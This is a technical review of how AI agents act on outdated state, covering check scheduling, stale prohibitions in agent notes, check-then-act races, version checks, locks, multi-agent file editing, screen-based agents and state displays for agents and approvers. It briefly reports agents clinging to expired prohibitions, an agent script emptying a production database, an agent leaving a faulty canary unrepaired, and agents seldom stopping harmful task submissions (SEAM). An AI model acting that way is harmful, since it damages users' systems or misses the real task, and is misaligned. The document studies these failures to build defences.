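**Ordinary work provides evidence without extra checks.** Whenever the agent encounters something it has a note about during a task, the scheduler compares what the agent finds with the note and updates the doubt attached to that note. Facts that the agent uses often therefore need few separate checks. The scheduler also makes these comparisons for facts it has withdrawn from use, so a fact that becomes true again can return to use without a separate check.

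**A check is worth the loss it prevents.** Let *ℓ* be the loss from using a fact that has changed, and *g* the loss from needlessly setting aside one that still holds. Using the fact has an expected loss of *qℓ*, and setting it aside has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*g*. A check that reveals the truth saves the smaller of these losses, which the agent would otherwise accept, so its value for one use of the fact is

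$$\min\big(q\ell,\ (1-q)g\big)$$

With *ℓ* = 10 and *g* = 4, the example continues as follows:

| Steps since the last check | Doubt | Expected loss from using the fact | Expected loss from setting it aside | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 42 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
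| Very many | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A check is most valuable where the two losses are equal, at a doubt of *g*/(*g* + *ℓ*) = 4/14, or about 0.29, and has no value when the agent is certain either way. Without a check, the agent would use the fact if its doubt were below 0.29 and set it aside if its doubt were higher.

The scheduler runs a check only if its value per step exceeds a threshold, which the paper calls a wage. To calculate the value per step, the scheduler multiplies the check's value by the number of times the agent will probably use the fact while the answer still matters, reduces the result if the place to check is out of the way, and divides by the number of steps the check takes. The wage rises when the agent keeps reaching its limit on checks and falls when it has checks to spare, though never below a minimum. If no check exceeds the wage, the agent continues with its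 task.

Suppose the agent expects to use the fact twice and the check takes three steps. At a doubt of 0.32, the check is worth 2 × 2.7 / 3, or about 1.8 per step. With a wage of 1, the scheduler would already have run it, about 18 steps after the previous check. With a wage of 2, the scheduler would never run it, because the check is worth at most 1.9 per step.

When a check shows that a fact has changed, the scheduler records the new value and keeps the old one. If the old value returns, the scheduler can look it up again.

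### ERRAND against simpler schedules

Wu and colleagues tested the scheduler in a scripted world where an agent running Qwen3-8B moved between sites and filled orders for 2,000 steps. The agent started with 26 true facts, which then changed without notice. With no checks, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a fact that was still true and 6.3% of those that relied on a fact that had changed.

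The next table compares the schedules. "Eager" checking always picks the most doubtful fact, regardless of whether the check is worth the steps it takes. The last row is an ideal case in which the harness hides all the outdated facts, and only those, from the agent.

| Schedule | Limit on checks, per 100 steps | Success on all relevant steps | Success on steps that used a stored fact | Steps spent on checks |
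|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 51.1% | 48.9% | 0% |
| Random | 12 | 60.8% | 55.4% | 10.6% |
| Fixed interval | 12 | 61.4% | 56.3% | 10.8% |
| Eager | 12 | 61.9% | 56.0% | 12.1% |
| ERRAND | 12 | 71.9% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| Eager | None | 67.4% | 59.9% | 70.7% |
| ERRAND | None | 71.4% | 58.6% | 11.0% |
| Outdated facts hidden | – | 53.8% | 70.9% | 0% |

With no limit, ERRAND did better overall than eager checking and used less than a sixth as many steps on checks. Eager checking did slightly better on steps that used a stored fact, but the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The overall figure is more useful to a builder because it also credits the agent for avoiding outdated facts. The narrower figure can be misleading, as in the last row, where hiding every outdated fact made the remaining ones very reliable but left the agent without information it needed.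 Overall success was lower there than with any schedule that made checks.

Identifying which facts to doubt contributed more to success than the scheduler's other parts. When the researchers made the scheduler treat confirmations and contradictions alike, success fell by 13.0 points. Removing the comparison with the wage lowered success by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance because each version was run only three times.

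A second scripted world tested expiry times. The researchers based these times on published estimates of how long facts last, then varied the speed of change tenfold. At the slowest speed, expiry times did almost as well as ERRAND, with 68.3% success against 69.7%. At the fastest, they fell to 46.7%, while ERRAND still reached 67.5%. This is good evidence against expiry times that nobody updates. It is weaker evidence against expiry times that a team adjusts after measuring how often its own settings change, which the study did not test.

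In one recorded case, ERRAND succeeded by luck. A note said that an item needed a short fuse, but at step 641 the requirement changed to a long one. The eager agent had checked the note at step 503, didn't check it again, and delivered the wrong item at step 720. ERRAND never chose to check that note. At step 690 it checked something else at the same site, saw the new requirement in passing, and delivered the right item at step 722. Its deadline for resolving the doubt was step 742, after the delivery, so without the lucky visit it would probably have failed too. The researchers picked this case by a rule that required one agent to fail and the other to succeed, so the overall rates are better evidence.

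The model is small by current standards, and the size of the benefit varied with the model used. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ERRAND's lead over eager checking shrank from 10.0 points to 2.1. Results from two model sizes are not enough to tell whether a much larger model would benefit more or would detect outdated facts without help.

The facts were also unusually convenient because each alternated between two values, whereas a database address can change to anything and may never change back. For the main world, the paper lists the rates of change among the scheduler's preset constants, taken from the same schedule that drove the changes. A company would have to estimate these rates. In the second world, the scheduler came within three points of a version that was told the overall speed of change, without being told it itself.

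### Old prohibitions that agents leave unchecked

ERRAND does not let the model choose its own checks. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) tested how well models make that choice themselves.

The agent worked on growth for a software company and inherited six one-line notes, each linked to the record behind it. According to one, a discount had brought in new customers but hurt renewals, and the company should not repeat it. That warning had been withdrawn in a later record, but nobody had updated the note. The agent could look up two of the six records. Then a competitor cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to decide what to do.

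Six Claude and GPT models looked up the record behind a warning in a note in 20.1% of 900 runs, less often than the 33% expected from picking two notes at random. When the same note left out the warning, they looked up its record in 66.9% of runs. When the warning was out of date and the models chose their own checks, their decisions followed the old note in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%).

These agents used the correction well once they saw it. When their own choice of checks led them to the new record, they followed it in all 32 runs. When the experimenter redirected one of the two checks to that record, decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74.0 percentage points. Ten other models gained 62.0 points on average. These results are more encouraging than those from STALE and FrozenLake, probably because the archive stated plainly that the new record replaced the old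 one.

The problem was worst when checks were scarce:

| Records the agent could look up | Runs in which it looked up the warning | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

So the models would check the warning, but they prioritized other notes. The study doesn't establish why. Nakayashiki points to earlier work in which agents mostly checked the notes that supported the plan they already had.

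Adding the date of the latest record to every note did not help. It changed how often agents checked the warning by −4.0 points (95% interval −11.3 to 3.3). Three of the six notes had newer records, and a date can't show which of the three changes matters. This is a reason to be careful with event notices that show the model only that something has changed.

A one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on an action the agent is considering worked far better. In a version with three such warnings, decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. An instruction to prefer the oldest notes had no effect. With only one check available, the first instruction led agents to the outdated warning in 43.7% of runs, not far above the 33% expected from choosing among the three warnings at random. The instruction mainly helped agents choose what kind of note to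 check, and two checks were usually enough to include the outdated one.

The instruction was tested on an easy case, because the outdated warning was about the action that had become tempting. Nakayashiki acknowledges that an agent following the instruction could miss an outdated note whose relevance is less obvious. The stores held only six notes, and the scenarios were artificial, so the results don't show how often old warnings mislead agents in practice.

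The error was also cautious, since an agent that believes an expired prohibition misses an opportunity. The opposite error is usually more dangerous. When the note had lost a warning that was still in force, agents went ahead with the discount in 32 of 150 runs. An instruction to check stated limits can't prevent this, because the limit is no longer in the note. A builder could broaden the instruction to cover any note that permits, forbids or recommends the planned action. If the billing agent had two checks for its forty inherited lines, it would then use them on the delivery setting and the manager's approval to send.

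## Joining the check to the action

Suppose the billing agent reads the delivery setting one last time, right before it sends the test invoices. Its reading is now under two seconds old instead of twenty-two minutes, but the colleague in accounts can still get in between:

| Time | Agent | Colleague in accounts | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:00.0 | Reads the setting and gets "sandbox" | | Sandbox |
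| 10:24:00.1 | The model starts working on its next tool call | | Sandbox |
| 10:24:01.2 | | Switches the setting | Live |
| 10:24:01.7 | The harness runs `send_invoices` | | Live |

An agent can read a setting correctly and still send 200 customers a made-up bill if the setting changes before it acts. The model takes up most of the time between the check and the action by reading the result and writing the next call.

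If changes come at random moments, the risk is roughly proportional to the length of the gap. If a switch occurs during one job in 200 when the gap is twenty-two minutes, the chance of a switch during a 1.7-second gap is about 1 in 155,000. A builder could reasonably accept that risk for a setting that one colleague changes now and then. But changes aren't always random. An attacker can wait for the check and then change the setting, and a colleague might switch to live as soon as the agent reports that the template is ready, which is also when the agent sends. Collisions also become much more common when dozens of agents write to the same system.

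Zheng and colleagues tested the worst case, in which a second program makes its change exactly between the check and the write. They ran 16 kinds of operation, such as promoting a data snapshot or revoking a role, on a PostgreSQL database. With the check, unsafe writes went through in 45.5% of trials, the same as without it. Five of the eleven scripted conditions (also 45.5%) involved a harmful change, so the check apparently stopped none of them.

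### Five remedies

These run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Remedy | Effect on the gap | What the system being changed must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck in the same step | Leaves a fraction of a second | A way to read the premise |
| Fused tool | Leaves a fraction of a second, and the model can't skip the check | A way to read the premise, and a tool that combines the two calls |
| Version check | Closes it for the item being written | A version number for each item, and a write command that tests it |
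| Lock | Closes it for everything locked | Locks that every writer must respect, and that expire |
| Reading the value at run time | Leaves no copy to go out of date | A fixed place to look up the current value |

In a same-step recheck, the harness checks the premise again after the model has finished writing the call, so the gap between the check and the action no longer includes the model's thinking time. A fused tool such as `send_test_invoices` does the check and the action in one call.

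A tool that combines the check and the action may still leave a gap between them. If it sends the billing system one request to read the setting and another to send the invoices, the colleague has less time to change the setting between the two requests but still can. The billing system can close this gap by testing the setting as part of sending. It would also have to fix the mode for the whole batch, because if the colleague changed the setting after the 80th email, the other 120 would go to customers.

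**Version checks.** Here the system gives each item a number that goes up with every change, and refuses a write based on an old number:

```
read(item):
    value, version = system.get(item)
    last_seen[item] = version        # the harness keeps this
    return value

write(item, new_value):
    as one indivisible step, inside the system:
        if system.version(item) != last_seen[item]:
            refuse, and return the current value
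        otherwise:
            save new_value and add 1 to the version
```

The comparison and the save have to be a single step inside the system. If the harness compares the numbers and then sends an ordinary write, it has only done another recheck. In a database, one command can do both:

```sql
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'sales-may' AND version = 17;
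```

If someone has changed the snapshot since the agent read version 17, the command matches no row and changes nothing. Many systems support similar checks. Web services have the `If-Match` header, Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines) has `resourceVersion`, and Amazon's DynamoDB database has condition expressions.

The harness should supply the version number, because models sometimes write the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small models. When the check used the number in the model's proposal, unsafe writes went through in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and if a harmful change raised the version to that number, the check passed. When the check used the number the harness had recorded at the read, no unsafe writes went through.

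A version check also blocks many writes that would have been safe. In the scripted database tests, it blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change. The alternative is to test the premises themselves by replacing `version = 17` with `validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false`. Such a check blocked no writes that followed a harmless change and let through no unsafe writes under the conditions it covered. With it, operations ended safely and completely in 74.4% of trials, compared with 38.1% with the version check.

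A list of premises protects only against the problems its writer anticipated. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. A version check catches every change to the item, including unexpected ones. It therefore seems the better default for writes that are hard to undo, where a needless refusal usually means only another read. Testing the premises makes more sense for frequent, low-stakes writes to busy items. Both checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds at the median, so speed isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

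Both forms are simplest when the premise is stored in the item that the command changes. `send_invoices` doesn't change the delivery setting, so the billing system would need to accept something like `send_invoices(expect_delivery="sandbox")` and compare that value with the current setting. If the premise is stored in another system, such as a permission service, the two systems have to coordinate.

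A lock stops everyone else from changing an item until the holder releases it. Databases usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent that takes a lock before it starts reasoning may hold it for minutes. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same items. When agents held locks throughout the task, they deadlocked (each waiting for another to release a lock) 0.81 times per trial, and the work was only 1.04 times as fast as when the agents ran one after another.

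Letting agents work freely and restarting any whose readings had changed was slower than taking turns (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With no coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

Cursor, the company behind the coding tool, had similar trouble. Its agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor later wrote that more prompting didn't help. Making writes fail if the state had changed was simpler and more robust than locking, but the agents remained confused about how to divide the work.

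Locks can still make sense, and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends them when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. A builder can avoid most of the waiting by having the harness take the lock only after the model has written its tool call, then check the state, write, and release the lock. In Zheng and colleagues' scripted tests, locking the database row during both the check and the write let no unsafe writes through.

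An agent can write code that looks up a server address each time the program starts, instead of copying the address into the program. In the Backslash experiment, scripts that read the secret key from its file were safe for this reason. But the script that emptied the production database was dangerous because it, too, looked up its target at run time.

A program should look up a value if the current one is always right, as it is for a key or a server address. A command to empty a database should name its target instead, because the current database may not be the intended one.

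### What TOCTOU-Bench measured

Lilienthal and Hong tested some of the weaker remedies on agents. They began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office and Slack accounts, and kept 66 that needed at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these as vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same. A change between the two calls could spoil such a task, but the label applies whether or not one occurs.

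| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls | Found 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% in the agent's |
| Fusing risky pairs into one tool | Average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |
| All three together | Runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% |

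Rewriting probably did little because the requests were already so explicit that they left the agent few choices. The monitor used GPT-4o to label risky pairs from the tools' descriptions, without the user's request or the agent's plan. Fusing worked much better, but the fuser can only replace the pairs that the monitor finds, so most vulnerable sequences would keep the full gap between check and action.

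The fall from 12% to 8% is weak evidence. If it covers all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell only from about eight to about five. It is also hard to reconcile with the planning results, where 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The monitor may have been used to count the vulnerable finished runs, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. In that case, the true share of vulnerable runs would be far higher than either figure.

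The main model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the separate test of fused tools used only the Slack environment. A newer model might respond better to a rewritten request, but it might also have a longer gap between check and action if it reasons at length before each call. Removing the model's thinking time from that gap should help any model, though the exact times will differ.

### Guards against editing a changed file

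Claude Code uses a kind of version check to avoid overwriting files that have changed since the agent read them, and other coding agents have similar guards. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness records when the agent reads each file. Before an edit, the harness compares that time with the file's modification time, allowing 50 milliseconds for imprecise clocks. If the file has changed since then, the harness rejects the edit and prompts the agent to read the file again. A separate lock on each file makes concurrent edits run one at a time.

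According to *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026), the Orchestral agent framework instead compares fingerprints of the file's contents. It also refuses to edit a file the agent has never read.

Fingerprints are probably safer than modification times, because programs that unpack archives often restore each file's old modification time. Comparing times could therefore fail to detect that a file was replaced by an older copy, as in the DataTalks.Club loss. Neither method is fully reliable if the harness checks the file and writes it in separate steps, because a person's text editor won't wait for the harness's lock and could change the file between the two.

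A larger weakness, which the Backslash experiment exposed, is that such a guard looks only at the file the agent is editing:

| Step | Event | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads `config.env`, which gives the server as `db-old` | Records the reading |
| 2 | The agent reads `connect.py` | Records the reading |
| 3 | A colleague changes the server in `config.env` to `db-new` | Nothing |
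| 4 | The agent writes `db-old` into `connect.py` | Finds `connect.py` unchanged and allows the edit |

The program gets the wrong address even though the guard works as designed at every step. If `connect.py` were a new file, the guard would have no earlier reading to compare. A shell command that writes to a file would normally bypass the guard too.

### Several agents in one workspace

The same problem becomes more frequent when several agents edit one project, because each agent's work keeps changing what the others have read. One answer is to extend the guard to everything the agent has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, do this in a system called STORM. It gives every file a version number and accepts a write only if

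$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read}$$

In the example above, STORM would refuse the edit to `connect.py` because `config.env` had changed, even though no other agent had changed `connect.py`. The researchers call this a stale dependency, to distinguish it from a direct conflict, in which another agent has changed the file being edited. STORM returns the current contents with the refusal and briefly reserves the file for the refused agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

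The researchers compared STORM with a single agent and with the common practice of giving each agent its own copy of the project and merging the copies afterwards. The teams had up to four agents plus a manager, and had to fill in the missing code in 16 Python projects. The table gives the average share of each project's tests that passed:

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
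| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but with Qwen and DeepSeek a single agent did slightly better than STORM on this measure. Part of STORM's lead over separate copies also depended on short comments its agents left in the code to explain what each block was for. Without these comments, Sonnet's score fell to 70.9%, losing about 12 of the 19 points by which STORM had beaten separate copies. The rest of the lead could come from the version check or from agents seeing each other's latest work.

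STORM can't refuse changes made through shell commands, only detect them afterwards. It also treats a whole file as one item, so two agents editing different functions in the same file block each other. For the same reason, an agent that reads many files before it writes will get many needless refusals.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) takes an approach closer to locking. Its agents work in a shared folder where software merges simultaneous edits automatically. Merging keeps every agent's text but can break the program, for example when two agents define the same function in incompatible ways. AgentRoom therefore lets an agent claim a file before writing to it, and rejects the claim if another agent already holds the file. The claims are advisory, so an agent can still write without one.

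On one task, building a financial ledger with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model graded the results from 0 to 1:

| Setup | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies merged afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared folder only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Shared folder and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| Full AgentRoom, with claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

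The lead over separate copies is unlikely to be chance. The score rose from 0.588 to 0.669 when claims and messages were added together, but that gain could be chance, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four. A claim covers only the file an agent is writing, so another agent can still change a file that the first one has read and relied on.

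Even STORM's broader rule can miss an error when two agents work on different items. Lyu and colleagues recorded one on a live Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty software image and repair it. Agent B had to create a "canary", a trial copy of one service called geo:

| Seconds | Event | Is the writer's reading of existing items current? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services and finds three with the faulty image, including geo | |
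| 4.5 | B reads geo's image, which is still faulty | |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with that image | Yes |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services on its list | Yes |

Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the faulty image, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. No two writes touched the same item. B's reading was correct when B used it, and the services that A repaired hadn't changed since A listed them, so a version check on each service would have passed both writes. The version check would also have to cover the list, which now had a fourth entry. A saw the canary in a final check but judged it to be outside its task.

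Lyu and colleagues' remedy is to notify an agent when someone changes something it has read, and let the agent decide whether its work needs repair. Their software can also undo writes that happened in the wrong order. On the ten workloads, correctness came within 5% of that achieved by running agents one at a time, while the system ran 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5% of trials with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

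That is encouraging, though the earlier file experiment found that agents often ignored a notice that a file had changed. The method also needs a way to reverse each write, and the billing agent can't unsend 200 emails.

Agents that only read can also cause errors. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes runs in which one agent wrote a support ticket twice, while another read the first version and passed on a decision based on it. Because the second agent wrote nothing, a check that runs only on writes never examined what it had read. A harness that passes work between agents should therefore check at each handover whether what the sender read is still current.

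### Screens that change while the agent reasons

Some agents work by looking at screenshots and clicking. An ordinary screen has no version number, and the gap between check and action is longer than in TOCTOU-Bench. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a colour-matching game, an agent chose the cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click, so it would have landed on the orange square.

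The simplest defence is to recheck the state in the same step as the action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) does this for web browsers by checking the page's structure and layout for relevant changes just before each action, then pausing and notifying the user if it finds any. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) takes a new screenshot before each click and cancels the click if it finds a suspicious change, while trying to ignore harmless ones such as a blinking cursor.

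Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, watches continuously instead. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters looks at the screen while the agent reasons, and answers fixed questions such as whether a dialog has appeared or the click's target is still there. Ordinary code then uses the answers to do one of three things:

- interrupt the agent's reasoning when a new event makes it obsolete
- void a finished action if its target has gone or something covers it
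- wake the agent for its next look once the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed wait

The researchers ran each task three times with an agent based on MiMo-V2.6-Flash. They counted an action as stale if it was valid on the screenshot but not on the screen at the moment of the click:

| Measure | No check | Screenshot check before each click | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale actions, desktop tasks | 17.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
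| Success, desktop tasks | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Success, changing web pages | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |

The screenshot check lowered success on changing web pages, mostly on live dashboards and brief notifications, because it couldn't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that mattered. A version check that blocks harmless changes has the same weakness.

NightWatch's strongest result is the fall in stale actions, while its gains in success are less certain. When the researchers rebuilt the plain agent with a fixed wait in their own software, it succeeded on 33.3% of the web tasks instead of 39.5%. That 6.2-point difference is larger than NightWatch's 4.7-point gain. With NightWatch, a second agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, took fewer stale actions on the desktop (11.8%, down from 17.2%) but did no better on the web tasks.

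Better timing probably prevented more stale actions on the desktop than cancelling them did. NightWatch cancelled only 0.03 actions and interrupted the agent 0.48 times per desktop task, too few to explain the drop in stale actions over roughly 30 steps. Cancelling mattered more on the changing web pages, where turning it off raised the share of actions whose target had changed before the click from 3.6% to 15.9%.

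NightWatch's last check before a click takes about a quarter of a second, so the screen can still change afterwards. With the fastest games and notifications, the screen changes faster than the agent can produce any action, and restarting the agent's reasoning doesn't help. For purchases and deletions, builders would do better to use the application's API, if it has one that can refuse outdated requests.

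## Showing current state to the agent and to the person approving

A state display is a short block of text that the harness keeps up to date and adds to the model's context. It gives the agent a chance to choose the correct action, while version checks and locks stop an outdated action after the agent has chosen it. The person who approves the agent's actions needs much the same facts but usually has less time to read them.

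### Designing a state display

The builder has several choices to make:

| Choice | Options | Usually the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to show | Everything the agent has read, or only what affects its next actions | Modes, and the files the agent is working on |
| Who refreshes them | The model, by calling a tool, or the harness, before each model call | The harness, because the model may not think to check |
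| Where they go | Before the history of tool calls, after it, or beside a particular call | After the history |
| Date and source | None, one time for the whole block, or a time and source for each fact | A time and source for each fact |
| Old readings | Leave them in the context, mark them as replaced, or remove them | Remove them from the context but keep them in the log |

For a coding agent in a project like the one in the Backslash experiment, the display might look like this:

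```
CURRENT STATE, read by the harness at 14:31:05
Branch       release-3.2 (was main until 14:22; you did not switch it)
Database     PRODUCTION (from config.env, read 14:31:05)
             reset_db.sh would empty this database
Folder       /work/shop
Permissions  You may edit files. Deleting data needs approval.
Files        config.env: changed at 14:22, after you read it
             connect.py: unchanged since your edit at 14:12
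Not checked  Mail server
```

The line about `reset_db.sh` states the consequence of the mode, so the model doesn't have to connect a database name to a script. The last line prevents a missing fact from being mistaken for a favorable one. The times are probably more useful to the harness and to anyone reading the log than to the model, since timestamps alone helped only some models slightly in the TicToc tests.

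A dangerous command still needs a check as it runs, because the branch can change after the harness builds the display.

### Why the context fills with old copies of files

Most harnesses keep an append-only history, adding each new tool call and result at the end and leaving earlier entries unchanged. When an agent reads a file, the file's text enters the history. If the agent then edits the file, the harness records the edit but keeps the old copy. Reading the file again adds another copy. The context may then hold three versions of one file, and only their order shows which is the latest.

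A harness could delete the old copies, but this can cost money. Model providers often charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it matches the start of the previous prompt, which is called prompt caching. If the harness changes an early entry, it loses the discount on everything after that entry.

*CORVUS* found that with Claude Sonnet 4, 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files the agent had already read. Some of these rereads were responses to a change, but agents also reread files to confirm that an edit had worked, or because the earlier copy was far back in the context.

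The paper's remedy is to keep file contents out of the history altogether:

1. The agent calls a tool named `sync_file` with the path of a file.
2. The harness adds the path to a list, and the history gains only a short marker such as "sync: config.env".
3. Before each model call, the harness reads every listed file from disk and puts the current text after the history.
4. For the next call, it builds this block again from scratch.

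The context holds at most one full copy of each listed file, and that copy includes any edit made before the model call began.

The researchers compared this with an otherwise identical agent on 573 programming tasks from two benchmarks. In the table, steps and costs are averages for the 382 tasks from SWE-PolyBench Verified, and the success rates cover both benchmarks:

| Model | Steps, ordinary → synced | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
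|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.9 → 11.4 | $0.64 → $0.45 | 19.2% → 20.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.9 → 26.0 | $4.23 → $2.36 | 25.8% → 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0 → 28.2 | $5.27 → $2.62 | 28.1% → 29.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.6 → 19.2 | $0.08 → $0.06 | 20.1% → 21.1% |

Duplicate reads fell by 22–86%, depending on the model and benchmark. On the other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, costs fell by 8–44%. Success rates changed by no more than about eight tasks out of 573. This is good evidence that synced files save work, but not that they prevent wrong results.

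The savings may also be smaller in practice. The Claude costs match a flat price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so they include no caching discount. An append-only history benefits more from that discount than a block the harness rebuilds each time.

Nobody else edited the files during these tests, so they don't show whether synced files help when a developer and an agent work on the same project. The paper predicts that they will, which seems likely. The method also covers only files that the agent has asked to sync. Text that the agent printed with a shell command stays in the history. An accurate copy of `reset_db.sh` also doesn't show which database the script will empty, so the display needs separate lines for modes.

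The researchers also tested putting the file contents before the history rather than after it, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 tasks. The ordinary agent averaged 45.7 steps, compared with 35.5 when the current files came before the history and 29.8 when they came after it. Success rates differed by only a task or two. Putting the files last also leaves the history unchanged, so the caching discount can still apply to it.

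*SEAM* (2026) gives another reason to put important facts close to the decision. The researchers paused agents on the final review page of a harmful task and asked whether to submit. When that page showed the fact that revealed the harm, agents answered "stop" in fewer than half of cases (29–45%), but asking reduced harmful submissions by 17–27 percentage points. When agents had read the fact several steps earlier, in an email, they answered "stop" in only 2–14% of cases, and asking made almost no difference to harmful submissions. Position may not fully explain this gap, because a site's own record and an email are also different kinds of source.

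### A record that a model maintains

Copying a file requires no judgement, but many tool results don't include every new value after a call. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to fill in the missing values. Their harness, E-Ledger, keeps two records outside the history. One holds current facts about the task, such as who owns a laptop. The other holds rules about hidden side effects, such as that assigning a laptop also changes its priority.

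After each action, a state-tracking model reads the result and updates the recorded facts. It must cite evidence for each update and list any conflicts and anything that needs rechecking. Its instructions include a rule for incomplete results: "An omitted field is unknown, not automatically false or unchanged." A separate program uses the recorded facts to check each proposed action against company policy.

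The researchers tested the harness on office tasks in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed, or correctly refused, without breaking a policy:

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger with no learned rules | E-Ledger with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
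| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Most of the gain came from the learned rules. Removing the record of current facts from the full GLM system lowered safe completion from 75% to 65%, while removing the rules lowered it to 40%. Each configuration was run only once on 20 test tasks, so the ten-point drop represents two tasks and is weak evidence that the record helps. The full system also cost two to five times as much to run as the plain agent.

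In one training task, the agent registered six pieces of equipment at prices from $5,000 to $10,500. The only error the evaluator reported was that the $10,500 item had a stored cost of $12,575. A model reviewing the run concluded that the system might raise prices above $10,000 and leave lower prices unchanged, and this guess was recorded as a fact.

In fact, the evaluator had stopped at the first error, and all six prices were wrong. E-Ledger tests such guesses in a fresh copy of the environment before recording them. It created items at $9,000 and $10,000, found stored costs of $10,850 and $12,000, and arrived at the real rule:

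$$\text{stored cost} = 1.15 \times \text{submitted cost} + 500$$

If the first guess had been recorded, the agent would have had a written reason not to check the five cheaper items. The state-tracking model also uses recorded rules to fill in changes that a tool didn't report, so one wrong rule can produce many wrong "current" values.

When the researchers skipped the tests and recorded guesses directly, the share of GLM's runs without a policy violation fell from 95% to 85%, and safe completion fell from 75% to 65%. Each drop is again two tasks. But the price example shows how the error arises, and the remedy is simple enough to adopt anyway. Ordinary code should fill in a state display wherever it can, and any value a model worked out should carry a label such as "inferred, not read".

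### Whether pilots notice mode indicators

An airliner's mode indicators are a state display that is always present but seldom needs action. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study of how pilots use them. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two airlines each flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers introduced several problems, including false mode indications, and later tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

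*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes an event in which the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would keep it from descending at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure beforehand that it was in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode on the display but did not correct it. They may not have noticed which mode it was, or may not have known what it would do. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised.

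People can miss a change even when the display highlights it. In *Autoflight Audit*, Rosenkrans (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, although a green box appeared briefly around each new mode. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which 11 of 12 pilots strayed well off their intended path after the researchers triggered mode changes, although the display announced each change normally.

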